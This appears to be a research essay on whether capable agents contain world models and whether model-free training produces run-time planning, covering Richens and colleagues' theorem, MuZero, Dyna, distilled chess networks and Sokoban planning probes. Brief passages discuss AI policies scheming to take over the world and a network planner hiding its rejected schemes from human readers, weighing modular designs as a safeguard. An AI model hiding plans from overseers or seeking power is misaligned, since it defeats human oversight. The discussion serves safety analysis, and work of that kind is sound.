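A world model, for this theorem, is an estimate of the transition probabilities with bounded error. For any agent that satisfies the regret bound with n greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂ such that

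|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound tightens as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, scaling as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

The proof consists of a procedure for reading the probabilities off the agent's choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. She offers the agent two alternative goals, each of which begins with a different action:

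- Take action a, then go to the lever and pull it m times, with the door opening at most k times.
- Take action b, then do the same, with the door opening more than k times.

The agent cannot influence how often the lever works, so its best choice is the more likely result. Its first action shows which result it chose. The researcher raises k one step at a time and records the value at which the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". She only needs to see the first action each time, so the agent never has to pull the lever during the questioning.

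### Recovering a probability from choices

Suppose the lever works with probability 0.7 and the goals involve ten pulls.

| k | Probability of at most k successes | Probability of more than k | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | At most k |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | At most k |

An optimal agent switches at k = 7, the median number of successes. The published algorithm uses the estimator (k* − ½)/m, where k* is the switching point. This gives 6.5/10, or 0.65, which is 0.05 too low. Richens and colleagues prove the general error bound with the simpler estimator k*/m, which gives exactly 0.70 here. Each pull adds two sub-goals and the initial action adds one, so the goals have depth 21, and the theorem limits the error to about 0.145.

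The exact answer is partly luck, because with ten pulls an optimal agent would switch at 7 for any probability between roughly 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, the agent would switch at 70, and the estimates would be 0.695 and 0.70. The error in the 0.70 estimate is guaranteed to be at most 0.046.

An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.2, it may choose the less likely result only if that result is at least 80% as likely as the other. No row in the table comes close to this, so the agent must still switch at 7. With δ = 0.5, either choice is acceptable at k = 6 and at k = 7, so the switch could come anywhere from 6 to 8, and the algorithm's estimate could range from 0.55 to 0.75.

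Even a very unreliable agent reveals an accurate model if the goals are deep enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 only has to do a tenth as well as the best possible policy, yet with 840 pulls the error bound falls to 0.05. However, the agent must do at least that well on goals with well over a thousand sub-goals.

This way of recovering a world model works poorly for rare events. If the lever opens the door once in a hundred pulls, the chance of no successes in ten is about 90%, so an optimal agent prefers "at most 0" from the start and the estimate k*/m is zero. The absolute error is only 0.01, but the recovered model omits the event, which matters if the rare result of pulling the lever is something harmful, such as a fire. Richens and colleagues observe that agents with a limited horizon or an imperfect success rate need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

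### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At depth 1 the error bound is useless because it divides by zero. That could have been a limitation of the proof, so Richens and colleagues examined this case separately. They proved that even if a myopic agent is optimal for every goal that must be met at the next step, its policy puts no limit on the transition probabilities.

This is because a myopic agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If it pulls the left lever when asked to open the door immediately, the left lever could work 90% of the time and the right one 20%, or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues complete the proof by imagining an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

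A myopic agent can have a detailed world model, but it doesn't need one to be optimal. If an optimal myopic agent chooses the left of two levers, its choice still shows that the left lever is at least as good as the right. An agent's choices reveal more when its goals are deeper, because it has to compare probabilities that depend on how often a lever works, not just on which lever is better.

### What the experiment tested

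Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a meaningful regret bound and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and at a depth setting of 50 the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

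For the agents with 500 steps of experience, raising the setting from 50 to 600 reduced the average error only from 0.157 to 0.155. Most of the remaining error probably came from mistakes in the agents' own knowledge, which questioning could not correct.

This is encouraging evidence that the method works despite uneven competence. However, the agents were model-based, so the result isn't evidence that model-free training produces world models. Each agent had learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to compute its choices. The researchers already knew these models existed, although the procedure had no access to them.

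### Weaker assumptions and uneven agents

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it cannot see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to this case and to agents that choose at random. For the latter, the proof requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. When δ is below ½, the agent must favour the likelier result whenever the difference in probability is large enough, so the researcher can again look for the switch.

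The extension to partial observability is less impressive than it looks. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent because, as Cifuentes explains, the goals have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and will eventually reach the lever and pull it the required number of times, so only the first choice takes any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent could achieve one without being able to tell that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow success might make the result false.

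His other improvement is to simplify the goals. Written as a formal goal, "at most 7 successes in 10" is a list of 968 alternative sequences. Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time, a run of successes or a run of failures. With the same lever, three successes in a row have probability 0.343, four in a row have probability 0.240, and a single failure has probability 0.3, so an optimal agent would choose three successes over one failure, but one failure over four successes. Those two choices imply that the lever's probability of success is between about 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the ten-pull goals gave. With goals of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n.

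The demand for competence at every goal is harder to defend. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic policy responds only to the current state and goal and is not optimal, no fixed δ below 1 can hold for it at every depth. For such agents, asking about ever deeper goals cannot alone make the recovered model as accurate as one likes.

They also argue against requiring uniform competence. Completing a task on a website may depend on one step, such as logging in, and an agent can be wrong about much of the site without affecting the result. So they certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends on that transition alone. For the lever with ten tries, their estimator would give about 0.68 for an optimal agent, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.045. They prove that outside the certified transitions, any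 model built from the agent's behaviour must differ significantly from the real environment. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can test what an agent knows only when the environment is already known.

The result also requires that the researcher can state each goal to the agent and compare the answers. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes this explicit task label. The agent receives only its own trajectory, so any information it has about the environment must be in its memory.

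### Causal models and changed environments

An agent may need to know more than the transition probabilities. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which. Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

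Suppose a lamp's heat trips a sensor within a single time step. The transition probabilities show how often the lamp and the sensor are on together, but almost any such pattern could also arise if the sensor switched on the lamp. An agent needs only the pattern to pursue goals in this room. To predict what would happen with a bulb that gives off no heat, it must also know that the lamp was affecting the sensor.

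This limits what testing an agent on many goals can establish. The agent might perform well enough to meet the theorem's conditions and still fail when somebody rearranges the room.

### Whether there is a model-free path

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. On their conference poster, this became "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The title of the proceedings version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), also uses a stronger verb, "need", where the other title has "contain".

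"Contain" is the better word because the theorem applies to agents trained by any method, so it doesn't rule out producing a general agent by model-free training. It implies that if such training succeeds, the agent will have learned the environment's dynamics. Training a general agent must therefore be at least as hard as learning an accurate model. In a domain where nobody can learn such a model, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long sequences of goals.

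The theorem is compatible with Brooks's advice about design, because a capable agent need not have an explicit representation of the world, and a robot with a few fixed reflexes is not general enough for the theorem to apply. But a designer who wants an agent that handles every deep goal in its world cannot avoid the difficulty of learning how that world works.

The theorem also leaves open whether the bare Go network has a world model. That network has only one goal, winning, so a researcher cannot offer it alternative goals and see when its choice switches. Language models accept many goals, but testing what they know about their environments raises separate problems. Richens and colleagues hope to extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. Their test environment alone had 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, many with probability zero,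 and they acknowledge that they need algorithms that scale better.

### Encoding a model and using one

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model in the sense that a researcher can work out the transition probabilities from the policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. Similarly, someone could learn about the moon's motion from a printed tide table, but a sailor who looks up the next high tide isn't calculating the moon's position. A lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the regret bound, and the procedure would recover accurate probabilities from it.

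The information may also be spread across the agent's responses to different goals. The estimate for the lever came from comparing the agent's answers to several goals, and for each goal the network only has to produce a or b. Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent's internal activity must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of that activity. This is true of the activity across the whole set of goals, but it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe would find the number 0.7 in any single forward pass.

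Older theorems in economics and decision theory have a related limitation. Savage's theorem, for example, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that even a policy that acts purely at random may be consistent with some beliefs and utility function. Those beliefs needn't have anything to do with the real environment. Their own theorem avoids this problem because the agent has to succeed in the real environment and the procedure recovers the real probabilities. But the theorem still establishes only the result of the agent's computation, and many different computations could produce the same choices.

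A system can also plan with models without ever storing anything that looks like its model of the world. For example, a planner could start with a rough plan and improve it in many small steps. At each step, it generates a batch of possible world models and scores each one by how well it fits the data. It then adjusts the plan to do better under those models, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and discards the batch. It never stores a best model or a probability for each possible model. Given enough steps, and if the adjustments converge, it should reach much the same plan as a system that first worked out its beliefs and then planned with them, though it would generally need more computation. Someone who inspected its memory would find a plan and perhaps a few half-used models, but no record of what it believed overall.

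This planner still passes the simulation test because its plan depends on the temporary models' predictions, so the example is consistent with the claim that planning uses models. But it shows that failing to find a stored model is poor evidence that a system isn't planning. Trained networks may usually store one good model because doing so is much more efficient, but showing this would require a separate proof or evidence from real networks.

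Researchers can test whether a network uses its information about the effects of actions by intervening on its representations, but Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular. They say that expecting an agent to adapt correctly after such an intervention comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. That is a fair warning if researchers take the adaptation for granted, but it has much less force if they measure it, because the network's choices might not have changed.

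## Whether the training method settles if a system plans

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents however they were trained. Planning is similarly independent of training, because a trained network's weights and input determine everything it computes. Suppose one laboratory trains a network using a learned simulator, another trains one purely by trial and error, and by an enormous coincidence the two networks end up with identical weights. They will then carry out the same operations on every input, so if one plans while in use, the other does too.

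A system also includes the program that runs its weights, though. AlphaGo Zero and the bare network had the same weights, but only AlphaGo Zero ran a tree search. The argument therefore has to compare both the weights and the program. For a recurrent network, the input also has to include any internal state left over from earlier steps. With those additions, the argument holds for all definitions of planning that concern what a system does at run time.

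In his comments on Garfinkel's answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith said that a policy that devises schemes to take over the world would worry him however it was produced. Hubinger and colleagues argue similarly about objectives, saying that once training has finished, a network's outputs depend only on what the network computes and no longer on the objective its designers used.

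### What training makes likelier

Different training methods will almost never produce the same weights, and some are much more likely than others to produce a planner. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a table that stores a separate answer for each input will never search, whatever method fills it in. They also sketch a model of when training would favour networks that search at run time.

The model treats training as a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidate policies. The environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its budget on tuning the policy for each situation, or on building a procedure that does x bits of optimisation afresh in whatever situation comes up. If the procedure costs f(x) bits to build, each situation gets a total of

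(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of run-time search uses up ten bits of training. Spending the whole budget on search then gives 100 bits for each kind of situation, however many kinds there are. Spending it all on tuning gives each kind 500 bits if there are two kinds, but only 10 if there are a hundred. The two options break even at ten kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. In real environments, situations overlap, so tuning for one usually helps with others. This makes the case for search weaker than the formula implies.

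Several other features of training may affect whether a system learns to plan. Training tends to favour simple policies, which can favour planning because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter to describe than the list of turns through one long maze. A limit on computing time has the opposite effect, because it favours rules of thumb worked out in advance. Gradient descent also changes the weights a little at a time, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useful only once most of its parts are in place. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates the arguments from simplicity, variety and difficulty, and concludes that together they make learned optimizers likely in capable systems. This is still a prediction, and the small steps of gradient descent are a reason to doubt it.

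Using a model during training is not one of these features, so a model-free method applied to a huge variety of tasks could favour run-time planning more strongly than a model-based method applied to one simple task.

### Four combinations

Systems can combine either kind of training with either kind of run-time behaviour.

| | Plans at run time | Does not plan at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **Model used in training** | AlphaZero, MuZero | Dyna with a reactive policy |
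| **No model used in training** | A recurrent network that has learned to plan | A value table learned by trial and error |

AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, uses tree search both to train its network and to choose its moves.

*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning* sets out the basic loop of Dyna, an early design by Richard Sutton. The agent decides whether its next experience will be real or hypothetical, picks a state, chooses an action and gets the next state from either the world or a model of it. It learns from both kinds of experience, but when it acts, it just follows its current policy. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes its execution as "fully reactive", with no planning between perception and action. The Dreamer programs belong in the same cell of the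 table. As He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) note in *What model does MuZero learn?*, they compute their policies entirely from imagined data, whereas Dyna mixes it with real data.

In its simplest form, a Q-learning agent is a value table that stores one number for each action in each state. The dispute is about recurrent networks. The independence argument shows that a recurrent network that plans is possible, but only evidence from inside real networks, such as those trained on the puzzle game Sokoban, can show that training produces one.

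### What MuZero's model has to predict

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game. MuZero had to do without them, and Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe the three learned functions that took their place:

- A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
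- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and gives the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and an estimate of value.

MuZero then runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's, using the dynamics function wherever AlphaZero would use the rules.

To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of real play and runs the model through the same actions for five steps. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted value with the later outcome, and the predicted action probabilities with those the tree search recommended. Training reduces the sum of these three errors, plus a penalty on large weights.

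The hidden states have no training target of their own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes. They don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, or correspond to real states of the game. The model can ignore clouds that drift across the background of a video game and never affect the score. It can also give the same hidden state to two positions that call for the same moves and lead to the same rewards.

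The theory behind this is called value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it always gives the right answer for

expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 4 and half the time to a state worth 0. A model in which the action always leads to a state worth 2 is wrong about what happens but gives the right expected value. If the state worth 0 became worth 10, the true expected value would be 7, and the model would no longer be right. So a value-equivalent model can be reliable for the purposes it was fitted to but misleading for others.

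*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a smoothness assumption, that minimising a variant of MuZero's training loss also minimises a measure of error in value equivalence. The proof concerns the policy that MuZero followed while gathering its data and does not extend to very different policies. In tests on the simple control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, Jinke He and colleagues found that the model predicted rewards less accurately the further a policy departed from the one that had gathered the data. This limited how much planning could improve MuZero's policy. The search partly avoided the problem by favouring actions that the network already rated highly, for which the model was more accurate.

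Schrittwieser and colleagues had found the learned model more robust in Go, where it supported search as well as the true rules did. This held even when MuZero searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training. On Atari games, extra search helped less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the move the network rated highest. They took this as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

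MuZero passes the simulation test because its choice of action depends on predicted consequences. But those consequences are rewards and values, and the model need not represent anything else. If breaking a vase had never affected its reward, a household robot with such a model might choose good routes across a room even though its model contained nothing about the vase in its way.

Discussions of MuZero also show that researchers apply the labels for training methods loosely. Jinke He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may work much as in "model-free planning", where designers arrange a network's layers to resemble planning but train the network on model-free objectives. TreeQN fits that description, yet Schrittwieser and colleagues discuss it as model-based learning.

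### A maze with a door

A small maze shows what people usually mean when they connect planning with model-based training. At the start, an agent can turn right to reach a prize worth 2, or left to reach a room with a prize worth 3 behind a door and another worth 1 in the open. After enough practice with the door open, an agent that plans and an agent that uses a learned value table will both turn left and collect the prize worth 3.

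Now someone shuts the door and tells the planner. Using its model, the planner values the left room at 1, the best prize still within reach there, and the right turn at 2, so it turns right on the next run.

The value table has no entry for whether the door is shut. Its estimates are 3 for turning left, 2 for turning right, 3 for trying the door and 1 for taking the open prize. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, a run ends when it takes a prize or tries the shut door, and there is no discounting. With a learning rate of 0.5, each experience moves an estimate halfway towards its new target.

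| Run | Estimate for turning left | Estimate for the door | What the agent does | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Turns left, tries the door | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | Turns left, tries the door | 0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | Turns left, takes the open prize | 1 |
| 4 | 1.625 | 0.75 | Turns right | 2 |

During the first run, the agent updates its estimate for turning left before it has tried the door, so that estimate stays at 3 until the next run. Even if someone edited the table by hand to set the door's estimate to zero, the estimate for turning left would still be 3 until the agent made that turn again.

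Part of the planner's advantage comes from being told the door is shut. Otherwise, it would also turn left on the first run and find out only then. It would then correct its model and turn right from the second run onwards, making one mistake instead of three.

A Dyna agent with a corrected model could make the same updates as in the table by imagining three runs before its next real one. It would then turn right on that real run, even though it doesn't compare predicted outcomes when it chooses. If it had to act before it had time to imagine those runs, it would still turn left.

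Sutton and Barto's textbook uses a similar example of a rat in a maze. It links model-free learning to what psychologists call habits, which a stimulus triggers more or less automatically, and model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowing what actions lead to. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* asks whether this comparison captures what AI safety researchers mean by goal-directedness. One reply objects that powerful model-free systems such as AlphaStar also seem fairly goal-directed. The comparison fits the value table because the table has no input for the door and no way to combine facts about the maze. Those limits come from using a small table and a fixed maze, and model-free training doesn't require either.

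### Training on many mazes

Suppose instead that a developer trains a network on thousands of mazes, still with a model-free method, and that the network's input shows each maze's layout, its prizes and which doors are open.

If every maze had the same prizes as the one above, the network would need only a reflex, which is to turn right when the door is shut. So let the prizes vary. Call the prize behind the door a, the open prize in the same room b and the prize on the right c, and let d be 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. The best policy is to turn left whenever

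max(d × a, b) > c

A network that always turns the correct way must compute something equivalent to this comparison. Its training didn't include the formula or require it to predict the next state, but using the formula is the best way to win prizes. Memorising the answers soon becomes infeasible as rooms are added, because twenty doors can be open or shut in over a million combinations, even before the prizes and layouts vary.

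When the input to such a network shows the original maze with the door shut, the network turns right on the first run, as the planner does. Its weights have not changed. It responds differently because its input is different, just as the planner does when told about the door.

The network might do this by working out what each turn leads to and comparing the results, in which case it would pass the simulation test. Or it might have learned a rule that happens to work. A participant in the discussion under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* gives the example of an agent that keeps its right hand on the wall. It will get through any maze whose walls are all connected, including mazes it has never seen, without having a model of them. Good performance on new mazes therefore does not show that training has produced a planner. A developer could make the wall-following rule fail by choosing mazes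 where the nearest prize is rarely the best one, but other shortcuts might remain.

### Search distilled into a network

Developers can also train a network to imitate a search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took ten million human chess games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained transformers on the resulting 15 billion or so examples to predict Stockfish's estimates.

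At each turn, the program gives the network the current position with each legal move, one at a time (about 30 on average), and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never generates the position that would follow. The largest network, with 16 layers and 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this, since almost every new game soon reaches positions nobody has played before.

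The network did less well against other programs. In the researchers' own tournament it scored 2,299, which was higher than AlphaZero's value network without search (1,992) but lower than the full AlphaZero program with 400 simulations a move (2,470) and Stockfish at the setting that had supplied the training data (2,711). Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach and that greater scale alone might not achieve it.

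In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a Q-learning network good at chess would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays good chess in a single pass per move, but it learned from billions of answers that a search had produced, so its success does not directly test the suggestion. Its success also does not show whether the network looks ahead internally or has learned very good rules for judging a move.

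Other researchers have since built chess networks that work without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network designed to play well rather than to copy a search engine faithfully. The network finds the only move that draws in a difficult position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network, trained with Stockfish 17, that can produce a move for any arrangement of the board.

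Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, and then varied the size of the search. On a 9×9 board, using ten times as much computation in training could make up for using about a fifteenth as much at run time, until the search had shrunk to a single position. For a network of fixed size, this means ten times the training would let a search of 60 positions shrink to about four.

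The result surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less computation at run time than in training. He explained that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions. Hubinger and colleagues' model divides the tuning budget by N for the same reason. Later studies, which *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises, found that playing strength also grows predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago. However, Jones's exchange rate comes from Hex and may not apply to other games.

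Two Hex programs of equal strength can therefore differ greatly in how much they search.

### What a fixed number of layers limits

A maze-solving network with too few layers may be unable to take distant prizes into account. Suppose it passes information about each prize back towards the start, one junction per layer. With 16 layers, it can take account of a prize 16 junctions away but not one 20 junctions away, however long it is trained.

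A wide network can partly escape this limit. It could join one-step routes into two-step routes, then those into four-step routes, covering 16 junctions in four rounds. But it would have to track routes between every pair of junctions, and a maze with a thousand junctions has almost half a million pairs. When a problem is too large for both a network's depth and its width, training can only teach the network shortcuts.

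Recurrence lifts this limit, because applying the same layers twenty times can carry information back across twenty junctions without adding weights. A recurrent network that gets extra time on the same input can therefore pass the thinking-time test. But many recurrent networks apply their layers only once per observation, so the environment changes while they carry out a long calculation.

MuZero gains depth in a similar way, since every simulated move applies the dynamics function again. In Go it slightly outperformed AlphaZero while using 16 residual blocks per position to AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that it may store computation in the search tree and build on it with each further step. MuZero's designers arranged these repeated steps into a search, whereas an ordinary recurrent network could carry out a similar procedure only if it learned to do so during training.

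### Planning by systems of parts

A system can also plan because of how an engineer connected its parts. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One AI system predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans that should do well on that prediction. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for other systems. Together these systems plan for high earnings within the law, even though none of them needs to have that as its own objective.

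The combination passes the simulation test, because the company's choice of plan depends on predicted earnings. Nobody could tell this from the training records of the individual systems. A developer could train each of them on labelled examples, without trial and error, and then use the same networks in a planner or in four unrelated products. AlphaGo Zero, a simpler case, plans by combining search code that cannot judge a position with a network that might not look ahead.

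In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel accepted that a large collection of systems could plan collectively, but he thought the difference between such a collection and a single network might matter a great deal for risk. For example, thousands of people with different skills, along with many pieces of software, have developed the International Space Station. If advanced AI is similarly spread across many systems, he argued, institutions may be a better guide to its behaviour than human psychology. Dangerous behaviour might come from how developers arranged the interactions between systems rather than from the training of any one network, which would make keeping people involved at certain points a more promising safeguard.

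Carlsmith agreed that this was an important possibility and, like Garfinkel, was more optimistic about cases where power-seeking arises only from the interaction of many systems. But he doubted that modularity alone would help much. A single trained network might have specialised parts and still be no easier to understand or control. And if developers have to use machine learning for basic cognitive tasks, much of the important work will happen inside the modules, so developers could face both opaque networks and an unwieldy institution.

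The company example suggests that modularity would help when people can read what the systems send each other. Plans and earnings forecasts pass from one system to another, so a person could read the rejected plans as well as the successful one. In a single network, the rejected plans might exist only as internal activity, which is how Garfinkel feared a planner could hide its failed schemes. The company would lose this advantage if its systems exchanged information in a form nobody could read. It might also choose to remove people from the process, since Carlsmith expects pressure to do so as they become the slowest part of it.

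## Planning found in game-playing networks trained without a model

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. This makes the game a popular test of planning. The best evidence that model-free training can produce a network that plans at run time also comes from Sokoban.

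### A network that behaves like a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without being given a model or layers arranged to resemble a search. They used a recurrent network called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), whose internal state consists of grids of numbers laid out like the board. Each layer updates the numbers at a square mainly from those at the same square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The version that did best across their tests has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, so each move gets nine layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a "tick".

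The network learned through ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, which did not require it to predict the next board. It trained on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. It received a reward for pushing a box onto a target, a much larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty at every step.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects on behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new levels, to learn from fairly little data and to do better with more time. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of test levels. I2A, an agent that uses a model to simulate future steps, solved 84%, and two networks whose layers imitate planning algorithms solved 56% and 57%. When the researchers raised the number of boxes to seven, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%. A DRC trained on just 10,000 levels did 6.5% worse on new levels than on the levels it had trained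 on.

The agent was made to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the trained network repeatedly processed the same board. This extra time improved its performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% with no change to its weights, so the DRC passes the thinking-time test. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

These results fit planning well, but a network could produce them in other ways. Extra time might help simply because information takes time to cross the board. The DRC has a shortcut that spreads averages and maximum values across the whole board, but most details pass only between neighbouring squares. A network that relied on rules of thumb might therefore need several ticks before a wall on the far side affected its next move. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that emulated a planning process almost perfectly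 should count as planning. Their behavioural tests could not distinguish such a network from one that had learned very good rules, so telling them apart required examining the network's internal computations.

### Reading plans from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC of the same depth on 8×8 boards and examined its internal activity. They count an agent as planning, with or without an explicit model, if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition is close to Carlsmith's, and an agent that met all three conditions would pass the simulation test.

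They guessed that a Sokoban planner would keep track of two things for every square on the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the agent had finished the level.

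They then trained linear probes to predict these values from the network's activity. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at one square, yet they did far better than probes given the board itself. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well made little difference, so the network seems to store its predictions about a square at that square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a piece missing. These routes changed from tick to tick. In one level, the network started with a direct route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box was heading for. Several routes could grow at once, and routes grew both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. This resembles bidirectional search,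 which works from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet.

The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples suggest that the network evaluates routes but don't show how often. The researchers also measured the effect of time across 1,000 levels. During five forced pauses, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the routes predicted the agent's later actions steadily better. The plan itself was improving, which makes the more mundane explanation of the gain from extra time less likely.

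### Changing the plan

To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They changed the internal activity so that the squares on the short route were marked "never", and added an arrow pointing into the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent to walk along in 200 levels and for a box to be pushed along in another 200. Each set was made by rotating and reflecting 25 original levels. For comparison, the researchers also made random changes of similar size to the activity.

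| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The first-layer result for boxes is not very impressive, because the random changes worked surprisingly often in some cases and their success varied widely. The third-layer results are much stronger. The researchers supplied only the start of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the plan. This would be hard to explain if each arrow were only a local instruction to turn.

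Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies began to benefit reliably from pausing only once the probes could read the two kinds of direction well. Across the copies, probe accuracy correlated strongly with the benefit from pausing. Many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, but it links the internal plans to the behaviour that Guez and colleagues found.

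### An agent that walks in circles

At about the same time, researchers at FAR.AI trained their own DRC with about 1.3 million weights. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) also found that the network represents a plan and acts on it. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The two teams shared an author, so this was not a fully independent replication.

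In tests on ordinary difficult levels rather than specially built ones, changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Changing the agent's own planned direction succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases on the same two measures.

Bush and colleagues had found the opposite, with more success in changing the agent's route than the box's. The difference in levels probably explains much of this discrepancy. The specially built levels tested only the agent's choice of path. On ordinary levels, the agent spends much of its time pushing boxes, and its planned direction matters only when it is not pushing one. The average for boxes was also low partly because changes that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end often failed.

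Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, before any irreversible push. The agent's plan was less accurate at the start of a circle than at comparable moments elsewhere, and it improved about 60% faster during the circle. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking, waiting replaced many of the circles.

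The circles therefore very likely give the network more time to compute. Model-free training had rewarded delay because an agent that pushed too soon would often ruin the level. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

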